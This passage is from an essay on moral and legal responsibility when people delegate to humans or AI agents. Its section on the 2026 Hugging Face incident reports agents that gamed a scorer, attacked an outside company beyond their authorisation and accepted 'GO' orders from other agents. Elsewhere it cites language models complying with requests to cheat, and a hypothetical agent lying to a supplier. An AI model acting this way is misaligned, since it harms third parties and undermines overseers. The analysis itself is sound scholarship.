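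This gives Milgram some support, but it doesn't show that people under orders form no intention. The volunteers still decided to press the key, and a person can do something intentionally while feeling detached from it. The orders also removed the volunteers' choice between two keys, and other experiments have found that having fewer options is enough to weaken binding. Whether binding measures a feeling of agency is also disputed. In *Intentional Binding Without Intentional Action*, Keisuke Suzuki and colleagues (2019) found a similar effect when people merely watched a virtual hand press a button, which suggests that binding may instead reflect a belief about cause and effect.

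A weaker feeling of agency also doesn't reduce anyone's responsibility by itself. If it did, a person could become less guilty by getting used to doing harm. The finding is more useful as a warning that people acting under orders may be less alert to the consequences, which is a problem if a principal relies on them to notice when an instruction has become harmful.

### What the agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to do

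No equivalent test exists for AI agents, but investigators can read the reasoning that some models write out as they work. An incident in July 2026 produced a great deal of it. While OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit weaknesses in software, some of the agents attacked Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts AI models and datasets. METR, which evaluates AI systems, investigated the incident with a researcher from Redwood Research. Their *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

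OpenAI had given each agent a target program and told it to exploit one particular flaw. Exploiting the target in any other way would count as failure. For many targets the specified flaw couldn't be exploited, which the test's designers hadn't intended. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among them.

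The agents' aims moved away from the assignment in stages. Many concluded that their task was impossible and began looking for a way to make the automated scorer pass them anyway. They then worked together to find a trick that would work for everyone. They hoped that Hugging Face's systems would contain something useful, though METR reports that they often had no clear idea how it would help. The table shows the reasons METR found among 100 agents that joined the attack during the busiest hour for joining, and an agent could have several.

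| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about the scorer, or gaining access to it | 97 |
| Finding a solution, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Gaining access to shared systems or login details | 66 |
| Seeing what turned up | 44 |
| Taking on work from another agent, or dividing up the labour | 25 |
| Getting the target program reset | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

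These counts are rough because AI agents did the classifying and the investigators had no time to check it closely. METR could not rule out that the analysis agents had given a misleading picture. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which also powered about 5% of the agents involved in the attack.

OpenAI says a primary motive was to cheat by looking up solutions, but METR concludes that the agents mostly wanted to find out how the scorer worked. METR estimates that this was the main motive for about 60 of the 100 agents, while about 30 were mainly looking for solutions or other agents' records. It admits that the two motives were often hard to tell apart.

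Ward and colleagues test for intention by considering whether an agent would still have acted as it did if the outcome had been certain anyway. Many agents already had the answer they were supposed to submit, having obtained it illegitimately, but carried on for days because they believed the scorer would check how they had found it. So they seem to have been trying to get a pass, not just the answer. OpenAI's scorer in fact made no such check, and the attack did nothing for their scores.

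These agents understood their instructions. One wrote that "the user only authorizes target server, not HF infra", meaning Hugging Face's systems. They resembled the agents in Xu and colleagues' tests that apparently received a limit and broke it anyway. But OpenAI found that training had sometimes rewarded similar cheating, so the aim of passing by any available route may have come from OpenAI, through its training rather than its instructions.

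OpenAI lists "agents adopting goals from one another" among four patterns that contributed to the incident. Agents gave each other assignments, and some agreed to experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks. One agent, asked to sacrifice its run, reasoned, "We should obey collective." Another stopped because it recognised that the user hadn't asked for an attack on an outside company. A fellow agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the agent that had stopped took this as authorisation and continued.

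A fellow agent had no authority to give that permission, so the agents adopted a goal without authorization. This complicates the idea of making AI agents safer by making them more willing to take direction. METR reports a researcher's suggestion that the agents behaved this way because OpenAI had trained them to collaborate in other settings, but METR didn't investigate this.

OpenAI quotes several agents that called the activity unethical and left, but according to METR, ethical doubts very rarely changed what agents did. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% joined in, though some may have done so only briefly. The similarity to Milgram's results is only in behaviour. The reasoning the agents wrote before acting may not fully explain why they acted.

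### Why blame need not shrink

Olle Blomberg, a philosopher at the University of Gothenburg, argues that a principal isn't necessarily less to blame for a result because the delegate made a new decision. Blomberg's *How to be morally responsible for another's free intentional action* compares two invented killings. In one, Stringer wants Mouzone dead and shoots him, knowing that the shot has an 80% chance of killing him. In the other, Stringer knows that Mouzone murdered the partner of a violent man called Omar, who believes the death was an accident. Stringer tells Omar the truth, knowing that there is an 80% chance that Omar will choose to kill Mouzone and succeed, and Omar freely does so.

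Blomberg argues that Stringer is as much to blame for the second killing as for the first. Stringer directly controls only the movement of his finger in one case and of his mouth in the other. He is responsible for what follows because he intended it, foresaw it and caused it in roughly the way he had planned. This principle makes a gunman responsible for a death as well as for moving his finger, and it still applies when the causal chain runs through another person's decision.

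Omar is fully to blame too. Each person's blame depends on his own intentions and on what he could foresee. If Omar kills Mouzone with a cruelty that Stringer had no reason to expect, only Omar is to blame for the cruelty. Blomberg rejects what he calls the "pie-model", in which each wrong carries a fixed amount of blame, so that blaming one person more means blaming the other less.

One objection is that nobody can cause another person's free action. Blomberg replies with a variation in which Stringer poisons Mouzone's food and Omar has the antidote. Omar decides whether Mouzone dies, but if he withholds the antidote, Stringer's poison has still caused the death. What Stringer says to Omar can likewise be a cause, even though Omar decides what to do.

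Another objection is that Stringer has too little control, because Omar might have changed his mind for many reasons. Oisín Deery and Eddy Nahmias hold that a person is responsible for a result only if her behaviour was its most robust cause, the one that would have produced it under the widest range of circumstances. When a second person acts, his own intention will usually be a more robust cause than anything the first person did. Blomberg answers that a murderer who uses an absurdly complicated machine is no less guilty just because the machine could easily have failed. In his view, guilt depends on whether the murderer could foresee that it would work. An employer can often foresee what her staff will do, because hierarchies make people more predictable.

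A third objection is that inherited responsibility is a lesser kind of responsibility. A drunk driver who kills a pedestrian seems less to blame than a deliberate killer, and his responsibility for the death comes from his earlier decision to drink. But Blomberg points out that if the driver had got drunk in order to run people over, nobody would think him less guilty than the deliberate killer. The ordinary drunk driver is less to blame because he was only reckless, not because his responsibility is inherited.

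These replies are convincing, but another step in the argument is weaker. Stringer only tells Omar something true, which is normally permissible, and Blomberg counts this as wrong because of what Stringer intends it to bring about. Philosophers who think bad intentions can't make a permissible act wrong will reject that step. They can still accept the conclusion about delegation, because instructing someone to commit a murder is wrong on almost any view.

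If Blomberg is right, one of Story's arguments is somewhat weaker. Story thought that a chief executive's responsibility for her press officer's lie was evidence that her intention had passed to him. On Blomberg's account, she is responsible because she meant to bring the lie about and succeeded, whether or not he decided for himself to tell it. Likewise, the hired accomplice's guilt does not reduce his employer's.

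The argument covers only principals who intend the wrong, and most principals don't. If the clinic manager met his target by deleting everyone who failed to answer a message, the director would not be fully to blame unless she had meant him to do it. Blomberg suggests that someone who recklessly or negligently brings about another's wrongdoing is partly to blame for it. This might apply to a director who set an impossible target and made it clear that she didn't care how the manager met it.

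### When one person deliberates and another acts

Saba Bazargan-Forward, a philosopher at the University of California, San Diego, gives a different reason for holding principals responsible. He argues in *Authority, Cooperation, and Accountability* (2022) that people can divide up what a single agent normally does alone, so that one deliberates about what to do and another carries it out. When they agree to this division, the deliberator's purposes bear on what the other person does, and the deliberator can be accountable for it.

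As Blomberg presents this view, the agreement itself creates the responsibility. On his own account, an agreement matters only because it helps the principal foresee what will happen. The two accounts lead to different conclusions when either the agreement or the influence is missing. Stringer and Omar have no agreement, so this division of labour can't explain why Stringer is to blame. Now suppose the director tells the manager to delete the names of patients who don't reply, but the manager has already decided to do so and her instruction has no effect on him. She hasn't caused the deletions, so Blomberg's principle doesn't apply. Bazargan-Forward could still hold her accountable, because the manager was acting on her behalf in a role they had both accepted.

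This example seems to favour Bazargan-Forward, since most people would be reluctant to excuse the director. But Blomberg could still blame her for giving an instruction she expected to work, and it isn't obvious that she also shares the blame for the deletions.

Bazargan-Forward's account also suits delegation because it lets responsibility follow each party's decisions. The director deliberated about the target, and the manager about how to reach it. If the evening sessions exhausted the nurses, that would result mainly from the manager's deliberation, although the director might have told him to consider it. The division is clearest for the kind of order Milgram's experimenter gave, which settled every step, and it becomes less clear as the principal leaves more to the delegate.

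Whether it applies to AI systems is less certain. An agreement needs two parties, and if Keshet is right that language models make no commitments, the clinic's scheduling agent can't be a party to one. Blomberg's account avoids this problem because it applies equally to a gun and to a free adult. If using either one doesn't reduce the principal's blame for a result she intended, using an AI agent, which falls somewhere between them, shouldn't either. We can therefore blame someone who uses an AI agent to do harm without first settling whether the agent has intentions.

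### Harm that nobody intended

The hard cases for AI are those where no person intended the harm. Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that nobody will be responsible for some of the harms caused by machines that learn from experience. In his view, people are responsible for what a machine does only if they know enough about its behaviour and have enough control over it. If the makers and users of a learning machine can't predict or control what it does once it has learned, they aren't responsible, and it isn't appropriate to blame the machine either. Robert Sparrow made a similar argument about autonomous weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007).

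In *Responsibility for Killer Robots* (2019), Johannes Himmelreich replies that a commander can be responsible for the outcome that a robot kills somebody, even though she didn't do the killing. She decided to send the robot, and she could have prevented the death by not sending it. Blomberg cites this position as close to his own, and argues that the distinction between being responsible for an action and being responsible for the outcome that someone performs it has no moral importance.

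Matthias's premise about prediction is also weaker than it looks. To be to blame for what a system does, a user need only foresee that it might do that kind of thing, not exactly what it will do. We don't excuse a dog owner who knows that his dog bites just because he didn't know whom it would bite. Similarly, if the clinic manager knew that the scheduling agent sometimes gave away urgent patients' appointments, he couldn't excuse himself by saying he couldn't have known which patient would lose out.

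A smaller gap remains. If the manager had given away an urgent appointment on purpose, he would be fully to blame for the consequences. If the agent gives it away because the manager was careless, the manager is less to blame, and there may be nobody else to blame for the rest. John Danaher calls a related problem the "retribution gap", in which people want somebody punished for a serious harm but can find nobody who deserves it. Accidents have always caused this problem, so the gap isn't in itself a reason to blame somebody anyway. But delegation to AI could turn more harms into accidents of this sort, and it gives principals a reason not to look too closely at what their agents do.

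In the Hugging Face attack, for example, OpenAI describes the agents' actions as unintended, and nothing in either report suggests that anyone at the company wanted the attack. OpenAI therefore can't be fully to blame in the way Stringer is. Whether it was negligent depends on what its staff should have expected and which precautions were reasonable, and the agents' aims can't settle that. Even if the agents formed aims of their own, that would not excuse the company if it should have known they might.

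### What people do when they can delegate

In experiments, people behave as though using a delegate makes selfishness more acceptable. In *Self-Interest through Delegation* (2010), John Hamman, George Loewenstein and Roberto Weber gave some volunteers $10 at a time to divide between themselves and a passive recipient. Others had to hire an agent to divide the money for them, and could change agents between rounds. Recipients got significantly less when agents divided the money, and in many cases close to nothing.

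Agents earned more when more principals hired them, so they had a reason to give little away without being asked. A principal who wanted more money only had to choose an agent with a record of giving little. The principal and the agent could then each say that the decision was the other's. On Blomberg's account, this excuse fails for a principal who chose the agent because she expected it to give little, since she foresaw and intended the result.

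In *Shifting the Blame* (2012), Björn Bartling and Urs Fischbacher tested whether such excuses work on the victims. The first of four players could divide 20 points equally, or give nine each to herself and a second player and one each to the other two. She could also let the second player choose. One of the last two players could then pay to take points from the others.

The first player received most of the punishment when she chose the unfair division herself, but when she delegated and the second player chose it, most of the punishment fell on him. The threat of punishment made first players much more likely to delegate, which suggests they expected blame to shift.

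Bartling and Fischbacher found that they could predict punishment quite well from how far each player's action had raised the probability of the unfair result:

$$\text{responsibility} \approx P(\text{unfair after the action}) - P(\text{unfair before the action})$$

Suppose the chance of an unfair division is 50% at the start and still 50% after the first player delegates. She has not raised it, and a second player who then chooses the unfair division raises it to 100%. This is a version of the pie-model, because the players' shares of responsibility always add up to the total rise in probability. Oddly, if the first player knew that the second was certain to be unfair, her delegating would raise the probability to 100% and leave him with no responsibility for a choice he made freely, whereas Blomberg would blame them both.

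People don't follow the formula consistently either. In *Shifting the Blame to a Powerless Intermediary* (2013), Regine Oexl and Zachary Grossman let the first player delegate to an intermediary who could only choose between two unfair divisions. People still punished the intermediary more, and the first player less, than when the first player had chosen directly.

These experiments measure punishment, which is not quite the same as blame. Punishers could deduct only a limited number of points, so any they took from the intermediary left fewer to take from the principal. This design may have encouraged people to treat blame as a fixed amount to be divided. Still, the results are a reason to expect that a principal who delegates a decision to an AI agent will sometimes escape criticism she deserves.

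### Dishonest instructions to people and machines

In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Nils Köbis and colleagues (2025) report 13 studies of delegation to machines, with more than 8,000 participants. In the main task, people saw the results of die rolls and earned more for reporting higher numbers, so they could gain by lying. Some reported the numbers themselves, and others had a machine do it. The researchers varied how people told the machine what to do.

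| How the report was made | Participants who stayed honest |
|---|---|
| Participants reported the rolls themselves | About 95% |
| They gave the machine an explicit rule for each number | About 75% |
| They chose examples for it to learn from | About half |
| They set a dial between accuracy and profit | 12–16% |

Using a machine made a modest difference when people had to spell out the lie, and a very large one when they only had to state a goal. A participant who turned the dial towards profit never had to say "report a six when you see a two", so she could tell herself that she had asked for profit and the machine had done the rest. If she knew what the machine would do, she is, by Blomberg's argument, as much to blame as someone who wrote the false numbers herself. If she avoided thinking about it, she is harder to classify, and the experiment can't distinguish between these two cases.

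Other studies in the series used written instructions and compared human delegates with language models, including GPT-4 and later systems such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet. People did not consistently ask machines to cheat more than they asked other people to. When the instructions called for complete dishonesty, fewer than half of the human delegates complied, even though they could earn more by doing so. The language models complied in a clear majority of cases. Most of these models date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may behave differently.

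Human delegates who decide for themselves are often a nuisance to the principal, but here their independence prevented many of the lies. Warnings added to language models' instructions were meant to have the same effect. General reminders to behave ethically helped only a little. The most effective warning stated exactly which kind of false report the model must not make and appeared alongside the user's request, but even that usually didn't stop all the cheating.

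## How the law assigns intent when one party acts for another

If the clinic manager hires a temporary doctor and the clinic refuses to pay her, a judge will ask whether the manager had authority to hire her, not whether he inherited the director's intention. Much of the law on acting for others works by attribution, which treats one party's act or knowledge as another's, regardless of what either was thinking. Criminal courts, however, look at what each person intended, which causes difficulties when software does something nobody intended.

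### Authority, knowledge and employment

In law, an agent is a person who agrees to act on a principal's behalf and under the principal's control. Here the clinic is the principal, and the director and the manager are both its agents. The main American summary of the rules is the *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006). The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and academics, compiled it largely from court decisions. It isn't legislation, but courts often follow it.

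Under the Restatement, an agent has actual authority to do something if he reasonably believes, from what the principal has communicated to him, that the principal wants him to do it. To be reasonable, his understanding must fit what the principal communicated and what a reasonable person in his position would infer from the circumstances (quoted in Ayres and Balkin, 2024, *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*).

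The director never mentioned evening sessions, but she asked for a shorter list and approved overtime, so the manager could reasonably infer that he was allowed to open them. If she had privately decided that evenings were too expensive, he would have kept his authority until he had notice of her decision. Cohen and Levesque's escape clause also depends on what the delegate believes about the principal. The legal rule is stricter, because the belief must be reasonable and must come from something the principal said or did. A canteen rumour that the director wanted Sunday sessions wouldn't authorise the manager to open them.

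A principal may have to honour a contract she has forbidden. Suppose a clinic's director has told the manager to stop hiring, but the clinic still lists him as its hiring manager, and a doctor who doesn't know about the ban accepts a job from him. He has apparent authority because the clinic led her to believe he could hire her. The clinic must honour the contract, although the manager's intention was the opposite of the director's.

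Courts attribute knowledge in a similar way. When a principal deals with outsiders, they generally treat the principal as having notice of what its agents know, if the information matters to the agents' duties. If a patient tells a clinic's receptionist that her pain is much worse and the receptionist forgets to pass this on, the clinic can't defend itself by saying it didn't know. Exceptions include cases where the agent was working against the principal or owed someone else a duty of confidence.

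The Restatement attributes an agent's knowledge to the principal but doesn't attribute a principal's knowledge to its agents, so the manager doesn't count as knowing about the inspection just because the clinic does. This is the opposite direction from inheritance, which would pass something from the principal to the delegate. Attribution also applies even if the principal never learned what the agent knew.

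An employer is also liable for wrongs that employees commit within the scope of their employment, even if it took every reasonable care. That scope depends partly on the employee's intention, because he is outside it if he is on a course of his own that he doesn't intend to serve any purpose of the employer. It takes little to stay within that scope. If the manager deleted patients from the list to meet his target, he would still be trying to serve the clinic, and the clinic would probably be liable for the harm however much the director disapproved. The director wouldn't be personally liable as his employer, since the clinic employs them both, but she might be liable for supervising him carelessly.

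### Crimes and innocent agents

Most serious crimes require a guilty state of mind as well as an act, and courts usually consider each person's mind separately. An employer doesn't become a thief because an employee steals. Ellerman's businessman and the accomplice he hired are both guilty of the robbery because each intended it. Companies are a partial exception, because American federal courts can convict a company of a crime that an employee committed in the course of the job and at least partly for the company's benefit.

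Sometimes only the instigator has a guilty mind. In an English case from 1840, Catherine Michael wanted to kill her baby. She gave the baby's nurse a bottle of laudanum, a solution of opium, and told her it was medicine. The nurse decided the baby didn't need it and left it on the mantelpiece. The nurse's five-year-old child later gave it to the baby, who died. The court convicted Michael of murder.

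Lawyers call the child an innocent agent. The child did what Michael wanted without sharing her intention, and the court treated the act as Michael's. The doctrine therefore assumes that the intent did not pass to the person who acted. If the nurse had known what was in the bottle and given it to the baby, she would have been guilty of murder too.

Someone who tells an AI agent to empty another person's bank account is in much the same position as Michael. A prosecutor might not need the doctrine, because a court could treat the software as a tool. But both approaches require someone to have a guilty mind. If an AI agent does something on its own initiative that would be fraud if a person did it, nobody may have had the intention that fraud requires. Prosecutors could still consider offences of recklessness or negligence, and the victim could bring a civil claim.

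### Contracts that nobody read

Contract law has had longer to adjust to software. A Connecticut statute that Ayres and Balkin quote lets the parties' "electronic agents" form a contract even if no individual knew what the programs were doing or reviewed the terms. Most American states have a similar rule. Despite the name, an electronic agent isn't an agent under the Restatement, which says in an official comment that computer programs are instruments of the people who use them. The rule about the receptionist's knowledge therefore doesn't apply directly to a program that receives the same message.

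The Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020) discusses an English case in which insurers had put their terms into software that issued policies automatically. The insurers had to honour the policies even though they didn't know about each one when the software issued it. By inviting brokers to use the software, they had agreed in advance to accept what it produced. The English court compared this to a ticket machine, whose owner makes an offer by holding it out as ready to take money.

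On this reasoning, a person's intention still matters, but it is general and formed in advance. The insurer intends to accept whatever policies the software issues within certain limits, and doesn't have to form a new intention for each customer. This reasoning is harder to apply when the software makes a deal its user would never have agreed to.

### Ten bitcoin for one ether

Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange in Singapore. On 13 April 2017 it changed some passwords but forgot to update the program that fetched prices from other exchanges. That program also placed most of the orders that kept the market going, so the number of orders gradually fell. On 19 April the exchange's software calculated that two customers who had borrowed ether might be unable to repay it, and automatically bought ether for them at the best price available.

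The best price available came from B2C2, a trading company whose software was offering ether at about 10 bitcoin each, roughly 250 times the going rate of 0.04. B2C2 sold about 309 ether for about 3,092 bitcoin in thirteen trades. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

B2C2's director, Maxime Boonen, had written the software. He had programmed it to use a price of 10 when there were too few orders to calculate a normal one, both to keep it running and to protect B2C2 if somebody accepted the offer in extreme conditions.

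Quoine argued that the contracts were invalid because the two customers had made a mistake. Under Singapore law, a contract is void if one party was mistaken about a fundamental term and the other knew it. A court can also set a contract aside if the other party did not know but should have, and behaved unconscionably. Nobody at B2C2 knew about these trades until they were over, so the judges had to decide whose knowledge counted and at what time.

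Four of the five appeal judges looked at what Boonen knew from the time he wrote the program until the trades happened. They asked whether he had known, or should have known, that only someone making a mistake would accept his price, and whether he had set out to exploit such mistakes. They accepted the trial judge's finding that he had not. They also thought the customers had been mistaken about how the exchange would operate, not about a term of the contracts. B2C2 won its claim for breach of contract.

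The fifth judge, Jonathan Mance, would have let Quoine cancel the trades. He asked what any reasonable trader would have thought on learning what had happened, and the answer was easy because Boonen had emailed Quoine at 6.15 the next morning about a "Major Quoine database breakdown". Mance wrote that computers are "outworkers, not overlords", and that using them didn't commit the parties to accepting an obvious malfunction. Quoine had made a similar argument, and the majority answered that both sides had chosen to trade without a right to review each deal and that a court shouldn't add one afterwards.

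### When no programmer chose the answer

At trial, the Singapore International Commercial Court (2019) expressly limited its reasoning to deterministic programs, which always produce the same output from the same input. The judge compared B2C2's software to a kitchen blender. He expected the law to develop for computers that could be said to have minds of their own, and he declined to decide the legal relationship between a computer and its programmer.

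Several commentators doubt that the programmer test suits such systems. *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law* points out that each step a deterministic program takes goes back to a programmer's decision, whereas a system that has learned from data may give different outputs for the same input. SCL's *Explainable machine learning* also questions whether the test suits machine learning. The law firm Kingsley Napley adds that even ordinary software may have a team of programmers, and it may be unclear which part caused the problem. Boonen was an unusually convenient witness because he had written the program and ran the company that used it.

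I think determinism is the wrong criterion for deciding when to look to the programmer's intent. A language model that always picks the most likely next word can, at least in principle, give the same answer every time, but no programmer chose that answer. A program that picks patients by lottery is unpredictable, yet its programmer chose the lottery and can explain why. The test was workable in Quoine because Boonen had personally chosen the number 10, so the court could examine his reasons.

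Part of the test might still carry over to trained systems. The Singapore Court of Appeal accepted that programmers can't predict the future, so it is enough for them to know about the kind of mistake that later occurs. It also counted anything the programmer or the person running the program learned before the contract was made. Suppose B2C2 had used a trained system and noticed in testing that it raised its prices whenever another trader's software failed. If B2C2 had left it running to profit from this, the test would count against the company even though nobody had programmed that behaviour.

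If nobody had noticed, B2C2 would probably have kept the money. A court can also ask what a reasonable person would have known, but that is hard to judge when a system's behaviour surprised everyone. Mance's approach avoids this problem because it does not depend on there being a programmer. However, it would leave traders unsure whether a judge would consider a surprising deal an obvious error.

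Lord Briggs of the UK Supreme Court was more confident. In a 2018 patent case, he remarked that courts already know how to find the governing mind of a corporation and would no doubt be able to do the same for robots. But a court can question a corporation's directors and employees about what they knew, whereas the developers and users of a trained model may honestly not know why it acted as it did.

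### Risky agents without intentions

Ayres and Balkin think courts can avoid this search. They argue that current AI programs have no intentions in the human sense, so people who use them might escape liability under laws that require intent. They propose objective standards instead, which compare conduct with what a reasonable person would do. Such standards are already common, as when judges interpret a contract by what a party appeared to mean rather than what it secretly meant.

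Under the proposal, courts would presume that an AI program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions where a legal rule requires intention. Where a rule requires a person to have acted knowingly or recklessly, courts would ask whether the people who designed, maintained or used the program took reasonable care. Only people or companies would be liable.

In American defamation law, for example, a public figure who sues over a false statement has to prove that the speaker knew it was false or recklessly ignored the possibility. If a language model invents a criminal record for a politician, Ayres and Balkin think it makes no sense to ask what the model knew. They would ask whether its designers chose the training material carefully, tested the model, filtered its output and kept it up to date, much as a court does with a defective product. A person who prompted the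 model to get defamatory material about the politician, true or not, and published the result would count as having the required state of mind.

Ayres and Balkin defend the lower threshold by explaining why people get a higher one. Courts require proof of what a speaker actually knew partly because people might otherwise avoid saying lawful and valuable things for fear of being sued. A program has no such fear and no political liberty to protect. But the companies that design and use programs do respond to the threat of lawsuits, and may block true statements about politicians to be safe. Ayres and Balkin also consider people who want to read what an AI writes, and answer that readers' interests don't protect a human speaker who defames somebody either. That doesn't fully answer the worry about companies, because the human speaker already has the benefit of the higher threshold.

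Ayres and Balkin's proposal could also be too lenient. They say that people shouldn't get a lower duty of care by replacing a human agent with an AI one. A clinic has to pay for a receptionist's carelessness even if it trained and supervised her perfectly. But if it replaced her with software and a court asked only whether the clinic had acted reasonably, a careful clinic would pay nothing for the same mistake. Ayres and Balkin could avoid this by treating the clinic as the software's employer. They include strict liability, which doesn't depend on fault, among their objective standards, but their worked examples rely on reasonable care.

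The proposal doesn't depend much on whether they are right that AI programs lack intentions. Even if Ward and colleagues' test showed that a system intended some harm, that would hardly be a reason to expect less care from the people who deployed it.

### The case for ascribing states of mind

In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) argue that courts should sometimes treat what an AI system does as intentional. They cite experiments in which AI agents persist with goals and develop strategies, and they propose a list of factors for deciding when conduct counts as intentional under a particular legal rule. They apply this approach to claims that a chatbot provider was responsible for users' deaths.

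The law firm Jones Walker separates three questions that people often treat as one: whether something is a legal person with rights (status), how to assign intent and responsibility (attribution), and how to handle liability, regulation and insurance (governance). A court could treat an AI system's conduct as intentional and attribute it to the company behind it without giving the system any rights.

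Suppose the clinic's scheduling agent falsely promises a staffing company 200 nursing shifts to get a discount. Fraud normally requires somebody to have known that the statement was false, or not to have cared, and nobody at the clinic knew about the promise. But the agent's records show that it had the true figure, 60, and tried several false ones until the price fell. A court would treat similar records as strong evidence of a human employee's intent, which it can't observe directly either. If it refused to draw the same conclusion about software, the staffing company might have only a weaker claim for carelessness.

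Ayres and Balkin would also let courts ascribe intentions to AI programs, but their presumption applies whether or not the system shows any sign of pursuing a goal, while Gervais and Nay's factors require evidence about the system. The presumption would be cheaper to apply because the parties wouldn't need experts to argue about what the model was doing, but the factors would better distinguish an agent that tried out five lies from one that misread a spreadsheet. That distinction seems important if the remedy is meant to punish.

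Making AI systems legal persons wouldn't obviously help. Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026) quotes a paper by Shruti Rajagopalan, who argues that personhood is neither necessary nor sufficient. Corporations, Hindu idols and rivers can be legal persons, but they act through human officeholders whom a court can find, question and replace. AI agents, by contrast, act without legal status and sometimes without any identifiable person who is responsible for them.

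### Closing off the autonomy defence

Legislators have so far concentrated on preventing companies from blaming the software. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) bars defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from arguing that the AI autonomously caused the alleged harm. The rule took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Baker Botts.

The California Senate Rules Committee's *AB 316* (2025), an analysis written for senators before the vote, found no case in which this defence had succeeded. Air Canada made a similar argument after its chatbot wrongly told a passenger, Jake Moffatt, that he could claim a bereavement discount after booking, saying the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". A Canadian tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay $812.02. It held Air Canada responsible for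 all the information on its website, whether it came from a chatbot or an ordinary page.

Legislators amended the California bill after business groups objected that it might stop defendants from presenting any evidence about how an AI system behaved. Defendants can still dispute causation and foreseeability, or argue that somebody else was partly at fault, and a plaintiff still has to prove the rest of the case. The rule doesn't ascribe any intention to the AI or its user. It defines AI as a system that works towards "explicit or implicit objectives", but applies regardless of whose objectives they are.

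A company that can't use "the AI did it" as a defence may instead argue that nobody could have predicted what the AI would do, which is close to the same argument. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, an article on American negligence law, expects developers to claim that a harm was unforeseeable because the AI caused it in a new or obscure way. The article argues that accepting this claim would misplace responsibility. This seems right when the general kind of harm was predictable, as a bite was for the dog's owner.

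International work has dealt mainly with contracts. The UNCITRAL Model Law on Automated Contracting (2024), a United Nations text that countries can choose to adopt, attributes an automated system's actions to the person who uses it for that purpose, unless the parties have agreed on another procedure. An unexpected result alone doesn't prevent attribution. An optional provision stops the other party from relying on an action that the user couldn't reasonably have expected, if that party knew or should have known this. The provision is closer to Mance's concern with obvious errors than to the majority's inquiry into the programmer's mind.

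*AI and the Law*, a 2025 discussion paper from the Law Commission of England and Wales, raises the possibility that nobody will be liable for some harms that AI causes, including where a legal rule requires a state of mind. It mentions legal personality for AI as one option but makes no recommendations for reform.

### The clinic in court

The table applies these rules to the clinic, assuming broadly American law. Real answers would depend on the state and on the details.

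| What happens | What a court would ask | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| The manager opens evening sessions after the director privately turns against them | Did he reasonably believe that she wanted them? | He had authority, so the clinic pays the staff |
| The scheduling agent orders nursing cover from a supplier's program and nobody reads the order | Had the clinic set the agent up to place such orders? | If so, the clinic has a contract, unless a rule about mistakes applies |
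| A patient tells the second AI agent that her pain is much worse, and no person sees the message | Should the clinic have made sure that such messages reached somebody? | The clinic is probably liable if the delay harmed her |
| The manager has the scheduling agent record false refusals, to shorten the list and earn a bonus | What did the manager know and intend? | He may be guilty of fraud, with the agent as his instrument |
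| The scheduling agent starts recording false refusals by itself | Did anyone know, or should anyone have known? | Probably no fraud by any person, but possibly a negligence claim |

In every row, the court looks for a person or an organisation and passes over the AI agents in between. It makes no difference that the second AI agent took its instructions from the scheduling agent rather than the manager. A software company that supplied either agent might share liability for a defective design, and the clinic could argue about how much of the fault was the company's. A court might reduce the patient's compensation if she had carelessly ignored a clear message, but it wouldn't start from Burgess's principle that responsibility lies downstream.

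If the list is too long in March, the director still answers to the board for her promise. Whether the manager has broken his own agreement with the clinic depends on its terms. An employee who promises reasonable efforts can keep that promise even if 430 patients are on the list at the end of March.

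## What to pass down a chain of delegates

A court can settle afterwards what the manager owed, but the director would rather focus on what she can control, which is what she tells him and what she asks him to tell her. She can't control what he thinks, so if he has to form his own intention, she should tell him whatever he needs to form the right one.

Armies have long faced this problem, because orders take time to arrive and the situation may have changed by then. The US Army teaches mission command, in which a commander explains what to achieve and why, and leaves most of the method to subordinates. It grew out of reforms in the Prussian army, whose officers in the field often understood a battle better than the general staff did.

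### Purpose, end state and briefing back

Under the US Army's manual *Mission Command* (2019), an order includes a short statement of the commander's intent. The statement covers the purpose of the operation and the end state (the conditions the commander wants when the operation ends). Commanders write it themselves and deliver it in person if they can, so that subordinates can ask questions.

Subordinates then explain the order back. Marine Corps University's *8-23 Brief Purpose* describes a confirmation brief, in which a subordinate tells the commander how he understands the intent, and the commander looks for gaps and conflicts with other units' plans. Chief Executive's *I Don’t Know What I’ve Said*, an article by a former battalion commander, adds a backbrief, which clarifies what each team member will contribute. The backbrief normally comes later, after subordinates have made their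 plans.

| Step | At the clinic | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| State the purpose | The director says that inspectors are coming, and when | The manager can still make sensible choices if his plan fails |
| State the end | A list of 400, with no urgent case delayed | Both of them can tell whether he has succeeded |
| Leave the means open | He chooses between evenings and Saturdays | He can use what he knows about staff and rooms |
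| Provide resources | She approves the overtime | He has what the task requires |
| Confirmation brief | He explains the task and its purpose in his own words | She can correct a misunderstanding before he starts planning |
| Backbrief | He describes his plan | She can spot gaps, and clashes with what the head nurse is doing |

The manual illustrates this with letters from the American Civil War. In April 1864, Ulysses S. Grant asked William Sherman to break up Joseph Johnston's army and damage the enemy's resources. He left the method to Sherman but asked to see his plan. Sherman replied six days later that he would keep Johnston too busy to send troops against Grant or another Union general, Nathaniel Banks. This reply was more useful than repeating the order, because it showed that Sherman understood how his campaign would help the others.

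The manual also requires commanders to make their intent clear to soldiers two levels down. If the clinic followed this rule, the scheduling agent would know about the inspection, and the second AI agent would know that the manager wanted a list of 400 with no urgent case delayed. Each agent could then notice when its immediate instructions no longer served the larger aim.

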